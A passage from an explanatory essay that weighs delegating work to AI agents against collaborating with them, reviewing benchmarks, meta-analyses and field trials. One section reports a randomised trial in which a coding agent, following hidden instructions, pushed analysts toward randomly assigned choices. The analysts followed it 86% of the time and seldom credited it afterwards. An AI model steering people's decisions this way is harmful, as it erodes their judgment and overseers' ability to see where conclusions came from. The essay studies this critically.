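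Newer models still have trouble, especially when the request changes. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) took existing benchmark tasks and invented a conversation history for each. The user might first ask for restaurants in New York then change this to Brooklyn, or finish a related task before moving on to the benchmark task. Every conversation ends with the benchmark task, so the original marking program still works. The table gives the percentage of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got right when each kind of change happened twice.

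| Kind of task | Single message | Details added | Details changed | Task switched | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 99.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 87.5 | 80.5 |
| Database queries | 80.0 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
| Search | 65.0 | 46.0 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 57.0 |
| Coding | 86.0 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |

In mathematics, GPT-5.5 handled added or corrected details well, but it handled a switch of task much less well. Its coding performance held up best when all three kinds of change were combined, though there were only 50 coding tasks, so a six-point difference amounts to three tasks. The older GPT-5.1 solved none of the coding tasks in that condition because it ran out of tool calls.

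In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and found larger losses. Average accuracy was 91.7% when the task came in one message and 55.4% when it came in pieces. Accuracy fell to 47.4% when the user also suggested a change and then rejected it, as when a customer buying four bags considers two, then stays with four. When a rejected suggestion led to a new error, the answer contained the rejected content about 60% of the time.

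This matters for collaboration because people who work together constantly suggest ideas and then drop them. Even asking questions can lower a model's accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5 got 88% of the coding tasks right when they arrived in pieces, but 58% when the user also asked two questions about an existing requirement. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 85% on coding tasks in every multi-message version, so not every model has this weakness.

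However, the averages probably overstate the problem. On database queries that arrived in pieces, seven of the eight models scored between 36% and 43%, although their scores differed a good deal on other tasks. The way the test presents or marks these queries may be lowering all of their scores. In mathematics, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 18 points when the task arrived in pieces, while Tack and colleagues' GPT-5.5 lost only 3 when details came late. Chen and colleagues split each task into more pieces, which may explain part of the difference. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that, in another test with questions that require several facts, GPT-5.6 Luna lost an average of 5.4 points when it had to work from the conversation history.

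All of these benchmarks start from a complete task with a known answer. The researchers then remove information, release it gradually, or script a change of mind. The results are good evidence of how well models handle omissions and keep track of a request. But they provide almost no evidence about people who discover what they want by looking at a draft, because, as in Shen and colleagues' travel-planning experiment, nothing the agent produces can change the user's real goal.

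### How simulated users differ from people

Most of these experiments also use a simulated user, which is cheap and lets researchers repeat a conversation thousands of times. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked how realistic such users are. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail service tasks, then ran the same tasks and agent with 31 simulated users.

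The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They tended to give all their details at once, while a real customer might write only that they needed help with a return. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. People were also more likely to complain when the agent got something wrong. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

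The best model scored 76.0 on a 100-point index of how closely a simulated customer's behaviour and ratings matched people's. Separate groups of people, compared with each other, scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing a customer. When Zhou and colleagues told a model what they had learned about real customers, some of its behaviour became more lifelike, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

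Simulated users are unreliable judges as well. In an example from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), the task was to make a package for a YouTube channel, including a logo and a banner. The simulated user approved about equally of an agent that delivered files and one that delivered only prompts for making them. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study of the same customer-service benchmark, finds that the mismatch between simulated and real users varies with task difficulty and users' demographic background.

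Simulated users can bias the experiments above in either direction. Those in the coding and tool-use tests have the missing text, so they nearly always answer a well-aimed question correctly, which means $q$ from the earlier example is close to 1. Real people forget, guess and misunderstand questions, so those tests probably overstate how much asking helps. By contrast, Laban and colleagues' simulated user reveals at most one fact per message, which is less than most people would reveal. However, they found that two models became unreliable even when the task was split into just two pieces.

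Zhou and colleagues' participants role-played customer-service scenarios, and the researchers caution that the findings may not extend to coding or research. *CollabSkill* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took the more expensive approach of pairing agents with 93 real workers on tasks from the workers' own occupations, partly because simulated users are so cooperative. But these tasks also came with a written prompt, so the experiment wasn't designed to test whether workers could have written one.

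### What better descriptions and reruns can fix

Supporters of delegation can accept most of this evidence and still draw the opposite conclusion. If models do worse when instructions arrive in pieces, people should give them all at once. Someone who has talked a task through can collect the decisions into one message and start a new conversation with it. Laban and colleagues' 95% result suggests that this would work well for requests whose details are settled.

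Restating the instructions in the old conversation is less effective than starting a new one with a complete description. On four of Laban and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% with the original instructions and 59.1% when it received them in pieces over several turns. Restating everything at the end raised the score to 76.6%, and restating everything so far at each turn raised it to only 65.3%. The new description should also leave out abandoned ideas, because Chen and colleagues found that a single message containing a suggestion and its rejection lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 84.2%.

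Stored context could fill many of the remaining gaps. An agent with a company's files and past requests may not need to be told that "quarter" means fiscal quarter. In Pu and colleagues' tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 still solved 92% of those that left out background knowledge, such as which team a report was for, though there were few such tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of real coding issues from incomplete descriptions, and being able to ask questions made no difference.

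But agents can't infer everything. Pu and colleagues created 233 incomplete versions of simulated office tasks, and agents reliably filled the gap in only 15. The researchers had deliberately removed details that looked important and hard to guess, so the proportion would be higher for ordinary omissions. They also found that a vague phrase such as "the file" could do more harm than leaving the detail out, since the agent might make a confident guess instead of noticing that something was missing. Even a perfect record of the request doesn't fully solve the problem. When Tack and colleagues restated the user's current request in full at every turn, GPT-5.5's score on database queries after a switch of task rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored when it received the whole request in a single message.

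The delegators' best answer to changing goals is to run the task again. In the invented example, suppose the agent goes ahead without asking, and the person always notices a wrong reading and has the agent redo the work. If noticing the error and restating the request takes $k$ off the value, the expected value is $10 - 0.3k$, which is higher than the value of asking first whenever $k$ is below about 3.3. As agents get faster and cheaper, it makes sense to skip many questions and correct the few wrong outputs.

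A finished output can also help people discover what they want. A designer who rejects a complete poster learns as much as one who rejects a sketch, and perhaps more. When this happens, delegating a task and rerunning it is close to collaboration, with a longer gap between the person's contributions.

Rerunning a task works only if the person can recognise a wrong result, which the data scientist with the coffee survey couldn't do, and if the first attempt can be undone. An agent can redraft an email as often as the user likes, but it can't take back one it has sent to a client. Rerunning also suits short tasks better than long ones. A user who changes their mind about a chart that took two minutes has lost little time, but if the agent has spent several days on a market analysis, an early look at its outline would probably have been worth the interruption.

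## Whether people improve the result

Even when the task description is complete, whether a person should take part in the work depends on whether they improve the result. Researchers test this in two ways. Some compare people who have AI with people who don't. Others compare a person and an AI working together with the same AI working alone. The two comparisons can lead to very different conclusions, even in one experiment.

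In 2024, Goh and colleagues tested physicians on diagnostic reasoning, with and without OpenAI's GPT-4. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The model alone scored 92%. From these results, a hospital would conclude that buying GPT-4 for its doctors would hardly help them, and that having doctors rework the model's diagnoses would make the diagnoses considerably worse.

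*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes two possible benefits of collaboration, augmentation and synergy. If $H$ is the person's performance alone, $A$ the AI's alone and $T$ their performance together, augmentation means $T > H$ and synergy means $T > \max(H, A)$. A worker choosing whether to use an agent needs to know whether it provides augmentation. The dispute over delegation depends more on whether $T > A$, because a person who adds nothing to the agent's output could have spent the time on something else.

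### What the experiments show on average

The best-known summary of this research is the meta-analysis that Tang and colleagues cited, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Because these experiments measured performance in different units, the summary converted each result to an effect size, roughly

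$$g = \frac{\text{mean together} - \text{mean alone}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

so a $g$ of 0.5 means that the combination did better by half a standard deviation. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update from October 2026, has far more data and covers more generative AI.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 update | 95% confidence interval for the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together, against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
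| Together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

People do better with AI than without it. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.53 puts the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. But a person and an AI working together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. The estimate for this second comparison is lower than in 2024, though the confidence interval is wide enough that the true figure may not have changed.

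The update has 1,955 effect sizes comparing people working with AI to people working alone, but only 171 comparing them to AI alone. More than 90% of the effect sizes therefore come from experiments that never tested the AI alone and can't show whether the person was needed.

The second comparison is also slightly biased against combinations, because the better of two measured averages tends to be too high by chance. If the person and the AI are equally good and researchers measure each with 50 trials, the higher average will be about 0.08 standard deviations too high, which is far too little to explain −0.35.

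Results vary widely between experiments, and *AutoAnalysis* attributes about 93% of the variation to something other than sampling error. Some of the variation in the 2024 data depended on which partner was better. The effect was $g = 0.46$ where people outperformed the AI and $g = -0.54$ where the AI outperformed people.

The type of task mattered too. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), human-AI combinations lost performance on decision tasks but gained on content creation. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall effect, which raised hopes that newer AI would work better with people, but the larger update gives those hopes little support.

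### Why a good agent is hard to improve on

In many decision tasks, the person sees the AI's answer and can only accept or overrule it. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability $a$. A reviewer overturns a share $d$ of its wrong answers and, by mistake, a share $e$ of its right ones. Together they are right with probability

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)d$$

This is higher than $a$ only if

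$$\frac{d}{e} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

A reviewer who corrects half of an AI's wrong answers and mistakenly overturns 5% of its right ones would raise accuracy from 75% to about 84%. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same reviewer would lower accuracy to about 93%, because there are so few errors that the reviewer would overturn more right answers than wrong ones. To improve on this AI, a reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one, compared with more than three times for the weaker AI.

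As AI improves, reviewers start to make its results worse unless they get better at telling its good answers from its bad ones. They are less likely to do harm on creative tasks, where they can add an idea or a missing fact without overruling the AI. Much knowledge work involves both adding information and overruling. For example, an analyst might tell the AI that a company has changed how it reports its sales, which adds information, and also reject the AI's statistical method, which overrules it.

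### Results against people working alone

Field experiments mostly test augmentation, meaning whether people do better with AI than without it. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Lakhani, 2026; working paper 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on performance, expertise and social engagement in teams. The researchers randomly assigned 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without an AI chat assistant. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it.

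The assistant also seemed to supply some of the expertise of a colleague from another department. Without it, research staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but both groups produced a more balanced mix when they used it. This is good evidence that AI can do part of a human teammate's job. But the experiment didn't test the AI alone, so it doesn't show how much the professionals added to what the AI could have produced.

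A much longer trial followed social scientists doing their own work. In March 2026, researchers recruited participants who weren't yet using coding agents, ranging from third-year doctoral students to full professors. The researchers randomly gave 400 of them Claude Code and surveyed them and a control group over the next six months. The recruitment notice from MIT, where the study ran, offered two months of access on accounts donated by Anthropic.

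Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that people given access to coding agents started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but didn't submit or post more papers.

Six months is short for academic publishing, so finished papers may still follow. The offer also changed people's habits only modestly. Of those given access, 39% used AI for robustness checks, which test whether a result holds under different assumptions, compared with 28% of the control group. For data cleaning, the figures were 34% and 25%. Because many people with access didn't use AI for these jobs and some in the control group did, the effect of using an agent regularly is probably larger than 14%.

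Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), an earlier survey by the same team, found much larger differences than the trial did. Users of coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers over the previous six months than other researchers in the same discipline and at the same career stage. The team warned that early adopters might already be more productive, and the trial makes this explanation more likely, since randomly assigned access produced no increase in papers. People who seek out an agent may also get more from it than people who receive one as part of a study.

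The survey found that users weren't submitting more papers to journals, perhaps because agents are more helpful for starting a project than for perfecting a paper. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar pattern in records from 718 software companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made coding more productive, but the gains didn't fully carry through to finished software. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for revision.

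These reviewers slowed the work but may also have improved it. A longer review with more corrections could mean that people are catching faults the agent introduced, or that agent-written code is harder to understand. Either way, measuring only how fast the agent and its user write code would overstate the benefit to the firm.

People can find AI helpful without producing better work. Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models*, had 80 students work in pairs to research four topics, such as air pollution and childhood autism. Each pair used a different tool for each topic:

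- ordinary Google Search;
- a plug-in that put search results into the pair's chat;
- an AI assistant that answered from its training alone;
- an AI agent that read the pair's conversation, searched the web and wrote an answer with sources.

The researchers varied which tool went with which topic and in what order. Pairs had up to 20 minutes to search and talk, then each student had 10 minutes to write a report alone.

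The AI tools made the work feel less demanding and helped the partners work together. The assistant without web access helped them most in sharing information and keeping track of each other's work. But the reports were richer when students used Google or the search plug-in. Gong and colleagues suggest that web pages gave students more material to select from, whereas the AI answers were already condensed. Students with AI wrote more of their reports in their own words. Longer writing sessions might have reduced the difference in richness, since copying from a web page helps when time is short.

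### Expert feedback on freelance jobs

Upwork, a marketplace where clients hire freelancers, tested agents working alone and with feedback from human experts. The company has a commercial interest in finding that agents need those experts. VentureBeat reported that the test used more than 300 real jobs from the platform, all priced under $500 and chosen because agents had a reasonable chance of completing them. Such jobs make up less than 6% of the value of work on Upwork. Freelancers wrote a scoring guide for each job and scored the agents' work before and after feedback, which took about 20 minutes per round.

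Upwork's headline was that feedback raised completion rates "by up to 70%". This is a relative increase, and the rates themselves rose by much less than 70 percentage points. For a comparison that Upwork didn't report, the last column of this table gives the share of jobs an agent would complete at least once in two attempts without feedback, if the attempts were independent.

| Work | Model | Alone | After feedback | Two independent attempts |
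|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data science and analytics | Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 93% | 87% |
| Engineering and architecture | GPT-5 | 30% | 50% | 51% |
| Sales and marketing | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 31% | 31% |

For two of the three, a second attempt alone could in principle account for the whole gain. In practice it would add less, because an agent that fails a job once is more likely than average to fail it again, and someone still has to recognise the successful version. The experts probably helped, but Upwork had no comparison group of agents that retried without help, so its figures can't be used to measure how much.

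The scoring covered only explicit requirements, not style or overall quality, so it could understate the experts' contribution. A copywriter, for example, may improve the tone of an advertisement without affecting whether it meets the brief. Upwork cautions that meeting the requirements doesn't mean a client would pay for the work. The peer-reviewed study is from late 2025, and all three models are now well behind the best.

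### Workers and agents on professional tasks

*CollabSkill*, a broader test by academic researchers, paired agents with 93 US-based workers from matching occupations. The workers had an average of 9.6 years' experience and completed 386 sessions on 165 tasks from GDPval and two similar collections, covering fields such as law and investment banking. For each session, Shao and colleagues chose one of five agents at random. The worker installed it, did the task with its help and submitted the finished files.

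An automated system scored each submission. An agent, Gemini CLI, first read the task and its reference files and wrote a 100-point marking guide, with 40 points for correctness, 25 for following the task's requirements, 20 for completeness and 15 for technical quality. Gemini CLI and Claude Code then each scored the submission, and the final score was the average of the two.

A high score might be due to a good agent or a skilled worker. To separate them, Shao and colleagues adapted a method that game companies use to rate players who compete in teams. It treats the score $y$ as a sum:

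$$y = s_A + s_H + \epsilon$$

where $s_A$ is the agent's skill, $s_H$ is the human's skill and $\epsilon$ is random noise with variance $\beta^2$. The method starts with an estimate of each skill and a variance that represents how uncertain the estimate is. After a session, it compares the score with what it expected and divides the difference according to those uncertainties.

For an invented example, take an agent with an estimated skill of 70 and a variance of 4. The worker is new, with an estimate of 0 and a variance of 16, and the noise variance is 30. The expected score is 70, but the pair scores 85, which is 15 points higher. The three variances add up to 50, so the new estimates are

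$$s_A: \; 70 + \frac{4}{50} \times 15 = 71.2 \qquad\qquad s_H: \; 0 + \frac{16}{50} \times 15 = 4.8$$

The other 9 points count as luck. The worker gets more of the credit than the agent because less was known about the worker. Both estimates also become more certain, with the agent's variance falling to 3.68 and the worker's to 10.88. If the worker also scores highly with other agents, the estimate of the worker's skill will keep rising. The method only works if the same workers use several agents, which random assignment made likely.

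### Rankings with and without people

Shao and colleagues ranked the agents by their estimated skill minus three standard deviations, which penalises uncertain estimates. They resampled the sessions 10,000 times and recalculated the ranking each time to test its stability. They also ran three of the agents alone on the same 165 tasks.

| Agent | Skill rating with workers | Share of samples in which it ranked first | Average score alone |
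|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | 76.7 | 71.3% | – |
| Claude Code | 74.8 | 23.3% | 77.2 |
| Codex | 71.3 | 3.6% | 78.0 |
| Manus | 71.2 | 1.4% | – |
| Gemini CLI | 69.6 | 0.4% | 79.4 |

The skill ratings and solo scores aren't on the same scale, because part of each joint score is credited to the worker, but the rankings within each column can be compared. The three agents tested both ways ranked in reverse order when they worked with people. Claude Cowork also ranked above Claude Code, although both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differ mainly in that Cowork has a graphical interface for people who don't write software, while Claude Code runs in a text terminal. A company that chose an agent by its solo scores might therefore choose the wrong one for its staff.

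That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than Shao and colleagues suggest. They put the probability that Claude Code is better than Codex with workers at more than 99.9%. That figure relies on implausibly small standard deviations of about 0.15 points for the agents' skills. The averages and correlations they publish imply that session scores had a standard deviation of about 23 points. Each agent took part in about 77 sessions, so even a simple average of its scores would have a standard error of about 2.6 points.

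The resampling results are more realistic, since Claude Cowork lost first place in more than a quarter of the samples. The solo scores are also very close, but separate benchmarks support Codex's lead over Claude Code when both work alone. On one of them, a scientific programming test called SciCode, Codex scored 54.6 and Claude Code 46.8. No separate benchmark supports Claude Code's lead with workers.

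Favouritism by the graders can't easily explain the reversal in rankings. Claude Code was one of the graders, and the two Claude agents ranked highest with workers, but the same graders ranked Claude Code last of the three when the agents worked alone.

### How much the workers added

Across all 386 sessions, the average score was 78.6. Three of the agents also worked alone, and averaged between 77.2 and 79.4 when they did. By this measure, experienced professionals added almost nothing on average to what the agents could do alone.

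But the results differed greatly with the worker's skill. Shao and colleagues divided the workers into quarters by estimated skill and compared each session with the same agent's solo attempt. Sessions with workers in the top quarter beat the solo attempt 74% of the time, compared with 27% for the bottom quarter.

Part of this gap comes from the method, because the skill estimates and win rates use the same session scores. Suppose all workers were equally good, and their scores and the agents' solo scores both varied by 23 points through luck. With about four sessions each, the luckiest quarter of workers would be rated the most skilled, and their sessions would beat the solo agent about 68% of the time, compared with about 32% for the unluckiest quarter. The gap due to luck would be smaller if some tasks were harder for everyone. A fairer test would estimate skill from some of each worker's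 sessions and calculate win rates from the others.

Some of the difference in skill appears to be real. Workers who said before the study that they were more familiar with language models earned higher skill ratings (a correlation of 0.30), as did those more comfortable delegating important work to an agent (0.24). Both correlations are modest, and most other attitudes didn't predict skill.

The number of messages a worker sent was almost unrelated to the score (correlation 0.05). This agrees with Imai and colleagues' finding that the amount of interaction is a poor target. A language model also checked each session log for 11 habits of effective AI use. Sessions averaged 84.7 when the worker said who the output was for and 68.1 when they didn't. Scores were also higher when workers gave examples of good work, described the desired tone, or stated the goal before asking for help.

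These habits may not have caused the better results. The tasks came with detailed written instructions, so a worker who pasted them in full might have appeared to specify the audience and format without any special skill. If so, part of the lesson is to give the agent all the available information, which supporters of delegation also recommend.

### Whether the test was fair to people

The experiment gave workers little chance to improve on the agent. One task was to prepare a spreadsheet itinerary for a trip to Istanbul. The marking guide gave 10 points for having exactly four tabs and 10 for listing the specified times correctly. Everything needed to earn those points was in the instructions, which the agent also had. Workers also couldn't draw on knowledge of a client, since there was no real one.

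Workers earned $20 per task, and the three best received bonuses of $50 to $100. That is little incentive to spend hours checking a legal memo or financial model. Some were also using their agent for the first time, after watching a tutorial video.

By contrast, the solo agents had a prompt written by AI researchers, with instructions on which fonts and software to use, where to save files and to check the formatting before submitting. Shao and colleagues were therefore comparing ordinary workers with agents that had expert guidance. An office worker who typed in only the task and left the agent to work alone might have got worse results. Still, a company could write such a prompt once and use it for thousands of tasks, so the comparison is realistic for organisations that delegate on a large scale.

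The automated scores are good enough to compare large groups of sessions, but not to judge any one session. Shao and colleagues compared the generated marking guides with official, human-written ones for 27 GDPval tasks and found that the generated guides covered 82% of the official criteria. On 135 submissions, scores from the two kinds of guide had a correlation of 0.66, or 0.72 after the researchers removed three outliers. The scores also miss improvements that neither kind of guide rewards, such as a more original argument.

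The experiment used agents from early 2026, including GPT-5.2 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Today's models would probably score higher alone, and if the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' data holds, workers will find it harder to improve the results on tasks like these. But better agents might also make better use of what a skilled worker tells them. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with newer agents.

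### How working with agents changed the workers' views

Shao and colleagues surveyed 76 of the workers before and after their sessions. On average, trust in agents to work accurately without oversight rose by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale, and comfort with delegating important work rose by 0.45. Workers also came to believe that agents could handle their typical tasks with half a level less human involvement on the Human Agency Scale, but the level of involvement they wanted didn't change significantly.

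Trust rose by 1.03 points among the less skilled half of the workers, compared with 0.16 among the more skilled half. No comparison group answered the survey twice without using an agent, so some of the change may have had other causes.

People whose involvement tends to lower the score could be sensible to trust the agent more, but this could also make them less likely to notice when it is wrong. Even experts seem prone to follow an agent's lead. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin found in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that experts went along with an agent's randomly assigned preference on 86% of analytical decisions.

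## Who makes the judgment calls

That 86% comes from a randomised trial of judgment calls that Anthropic published in October 2026. For such decisions, whose values and assumptions determine the result matters more than whether a person raises the agent's score. Supporters of all three ways of working expect people to keep these decisions. Under delegation, the person makes them in the task description or at review. Under collaboration, the person makes them along the way. When the agent leads, it is supposed to ask the person.

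### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Herdağdelen and colleagues recruited 50 people who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. Each used Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on a task for a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of the cooperative's members had signed up for an advice service, and the board wanted to know whether to extend it to everyone or end it. Extending the service would be worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but the board hadn't defined productivity, so the analysts had to choose a definition.

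One option was crop yield per hectare and the other was yield per unit of operating cost. Suppose a farm has 100 hectares, harvests 600 tonnes and spends $60,000. After taking the advice, it harvests 630 tonnes but spends $62,400 because it buys more fertiliser. Yield per hectare rises by 5%, which clears the board's threshold, but yield per dollar rises by only 1%, which doesn't. A cooperative that is short of land would probably care more about the first measure, and one that is short of cash about the second. These numbers are invented, but each choice in the trial could also change the estimate by several percentage points.

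For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to raise that option at the right moment and make the best honest case for it. It was not allowed to invent data or hide awkward results, and it could change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The table shows how often analysts followed the agent on each of the four analytical choices, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial.

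| Choice | One option | The other option | Went with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to their production | 90% |
| Comparison | Change over time in farms that joined, against change in the others | Direct comparison, adjusted for differences between farms | 82% |
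| Coverage | Farms that joined | The whole membership | 81% |

If the agent had no influence, analysts would have matched a coin flip about half the time. Let $a$ be the share who choose an option when the agent favours it, and $b$ the share who choose it when the agent favours the alternative. With equal numbers on each side, the average rate of agreement is $\frac{a + (1-b)}{2}$, so

$$a - b = 2 \times 0.86 - 1 = 0.72$$

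Roughly 72 of every 100 choices would have been different if the coin had landed the other way. The 95% confidence interval runs from 60 to 83, so the effect is large even at the low end.

Many analysts probably had no view for the agent to change. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that the agent stated its preference first on about three-quarters of the decisions. On 39%, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives.

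But the agent could also change analysts' minds. In 38 cases, the analyst stated a preference before the agent did. Analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. When Claude Code recommended something else on two of the decisions, the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

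These analysts had all passed a test on causal inference, but they were new to the subject of farm advice, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), how far they followed the agent did not reliably vary with their experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI. A sample of 50 could have revealed only large differences, so greater expertise may still offer some protection.

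### How the choices shaped the recommendation

The agent also favoured a side on the final recommendation, but its direct effect there was much smaller. 54% of analysts recommended extending the service when the agent favoured it, compared with 36% when the agent opposed it. The main estimate of the effect was 17 percentage points and was not statistically significant ($p = 0.069$). There was no clear evidence that the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate (23 points, $p = 0.110$).

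This is less reassuring than it looks, because the agent had already influenced the estimate. Once an analyst had estimated the rise in productivity, the board's threshold largely determined the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the coin flips for the four earlier choices to predict whether each analyst would recommend extending or discontinuing the service. Their predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

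The 82% figure needs a test on new participants. The four coin flips have 16 possible combinations, with only about three analysts for each. Even if the flips had no effect, a rule fitted afterwards to so few people could predict about 76% of their recommendations by chance.

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This hardly matters for the 86% result, which is too large to come from flexible analysis, but the choice of analysis could determine whether the smaller effects are significant.

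### What the analysts reported afterwards

After the task, the analysts explained each choice without access to their conversation with the agent. Most remembered their choices correctly. 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on all four choices were about as confident in their recommendation as the rest (71 versus 73 on a 100-point scale).

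Few people mentioned the agent's role, but that doesn't prove they were hiding it or had forgotten it. The questionnaire asked why they chose one option over the other, and someone persuaded by a good argument will naturally give that argument. But someone reading the explanation, such as a manager, can't tell from it whether an analyst weighed both options or heard a case for only one.

Long before AI agents existed, people also misjudged what had influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price influenced the professionals' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, while the professionals mostly denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgment.

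### Who decides in ordinary coding sessions

A much larger study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), seems to show people firmly in charge. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, classified each as planning or execution, and credited it to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take or what counts as finished, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

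The trial's choices of measure and method would count as planning, yet the agent largely determined them. Both findings can be true because the person who states a decision in a transcript may be following the agent's recommendation. Suppose Claude gives two good reasons for measuring yield per hectare, and the analyst types "yes, use yield per hectare". Someone reading the transcript could fairly credit the analyst, who gave the instruction. An experiment can test whether Claude caused that instruction by changing Claude's recommendation and seeing whether the instruction changes too, as the trial did with its coin flips.

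The two studies also cover different decisions. Planning in the coding sessions includes choosing what to build, whereas the trial's researchers had fixed that in advance. A shop owner who asks Claude for an invoicing page has already made that choice without its help. The 70% figure is therefore good evidence that people set the direction of their coding work, but it can't show how many of their later decisions began as Claude's suggestions.

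In the same sessions, novices succeeded less often than people with more expertise. The language model rated how well each person seemed to understand the task, from novice to expert, based on how precise their instructions were, what they asked Claude to check, and who corrected whom. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the person seemed to have achieved their aim and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. After adjustments for the kind and value of the work, 15% of novice sessions were verified successes, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions with people rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without any code written, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else.

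Knowing the problem mattered more than being a programmer. People in software-related occupations had verified successes in 34% of their sessions that produced code, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert at that task, even without knowing the programming language.

However, the expertise ratings and the success ratings come from the same transcripts. When a session goes badly, Claude has more occasions to correct the person, which can make that person look less expert. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used the finished work. Part of the gap between novices and others may therefore come from how Anthropic measured expertise and success.

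Experts also let Claude do more per prompt. A typical expert prompt led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Experts don't necessarily watch every step, at least on familiar work.

### Why checking the output is difficult

The pattern looks different on unfamiliar work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud while using the same agent on a data-science task. The company had used the task to assess job applicants, who had several days to complete it without AI. The participants had 30 minutes and an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

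The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The dataset didn't record who had left, as participants were told in the instructions, so they had to construct a substitute label. This created a risk of label leakage. For instance, an agent might label employees who work long hours and rarely meet their manager as likely leavers, then train a model to predict that label from working hours and meetings. The model can be over 90% accurate just by recovering the agent's own rule, so its accuracy is not evidence that it can predict who actually leaves.

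Of the 15 participants who built a model, 11 built one with this fault, and none of them noticed. Four of the 11 counted as experts, based on their own ratings of their data-science experience and skills. Two participants had asked agents to check the work, one by having agents criticise each other and the other by asking whether the output met the requirements, but both produced complete notebooks that contained the fault.

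Delegation helped people finish more of the task. The nine who pasted the instructions into the agent completed 82% of the requirements on average, while the five who explored the data and divided up the problem completed 18%. But people who were more involved tended to understand the result better, which is a benefit in itself.

Ma and colleagues write that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Validity scores averaged 51% for those who pasted the instructions and 65% for those who explored, a modest gap between two small groups. The scores also left out parts of the task that a participant never reached. Someone who spends half an hour exploring the data and never trains a model can't make the leakage mistake. Among people who built a model, the mistake appeared at similar rates in experts' notebooks (four of six) and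 novices' (seven of nine).

In a later exercise without AI, participants reviewed a flawed analysis of the same dataset. More than half caught most of the errors visible in the text, but nobody caught a passage that explained what a negative correlation would mean even though the reported correlations were about −0.005, or practically zero. To find that mistake, a reviewer had to compare the claim with the numbers. During the main task, one participant kept reading the agent's work while admitting to not understanding it well enough to find faults.

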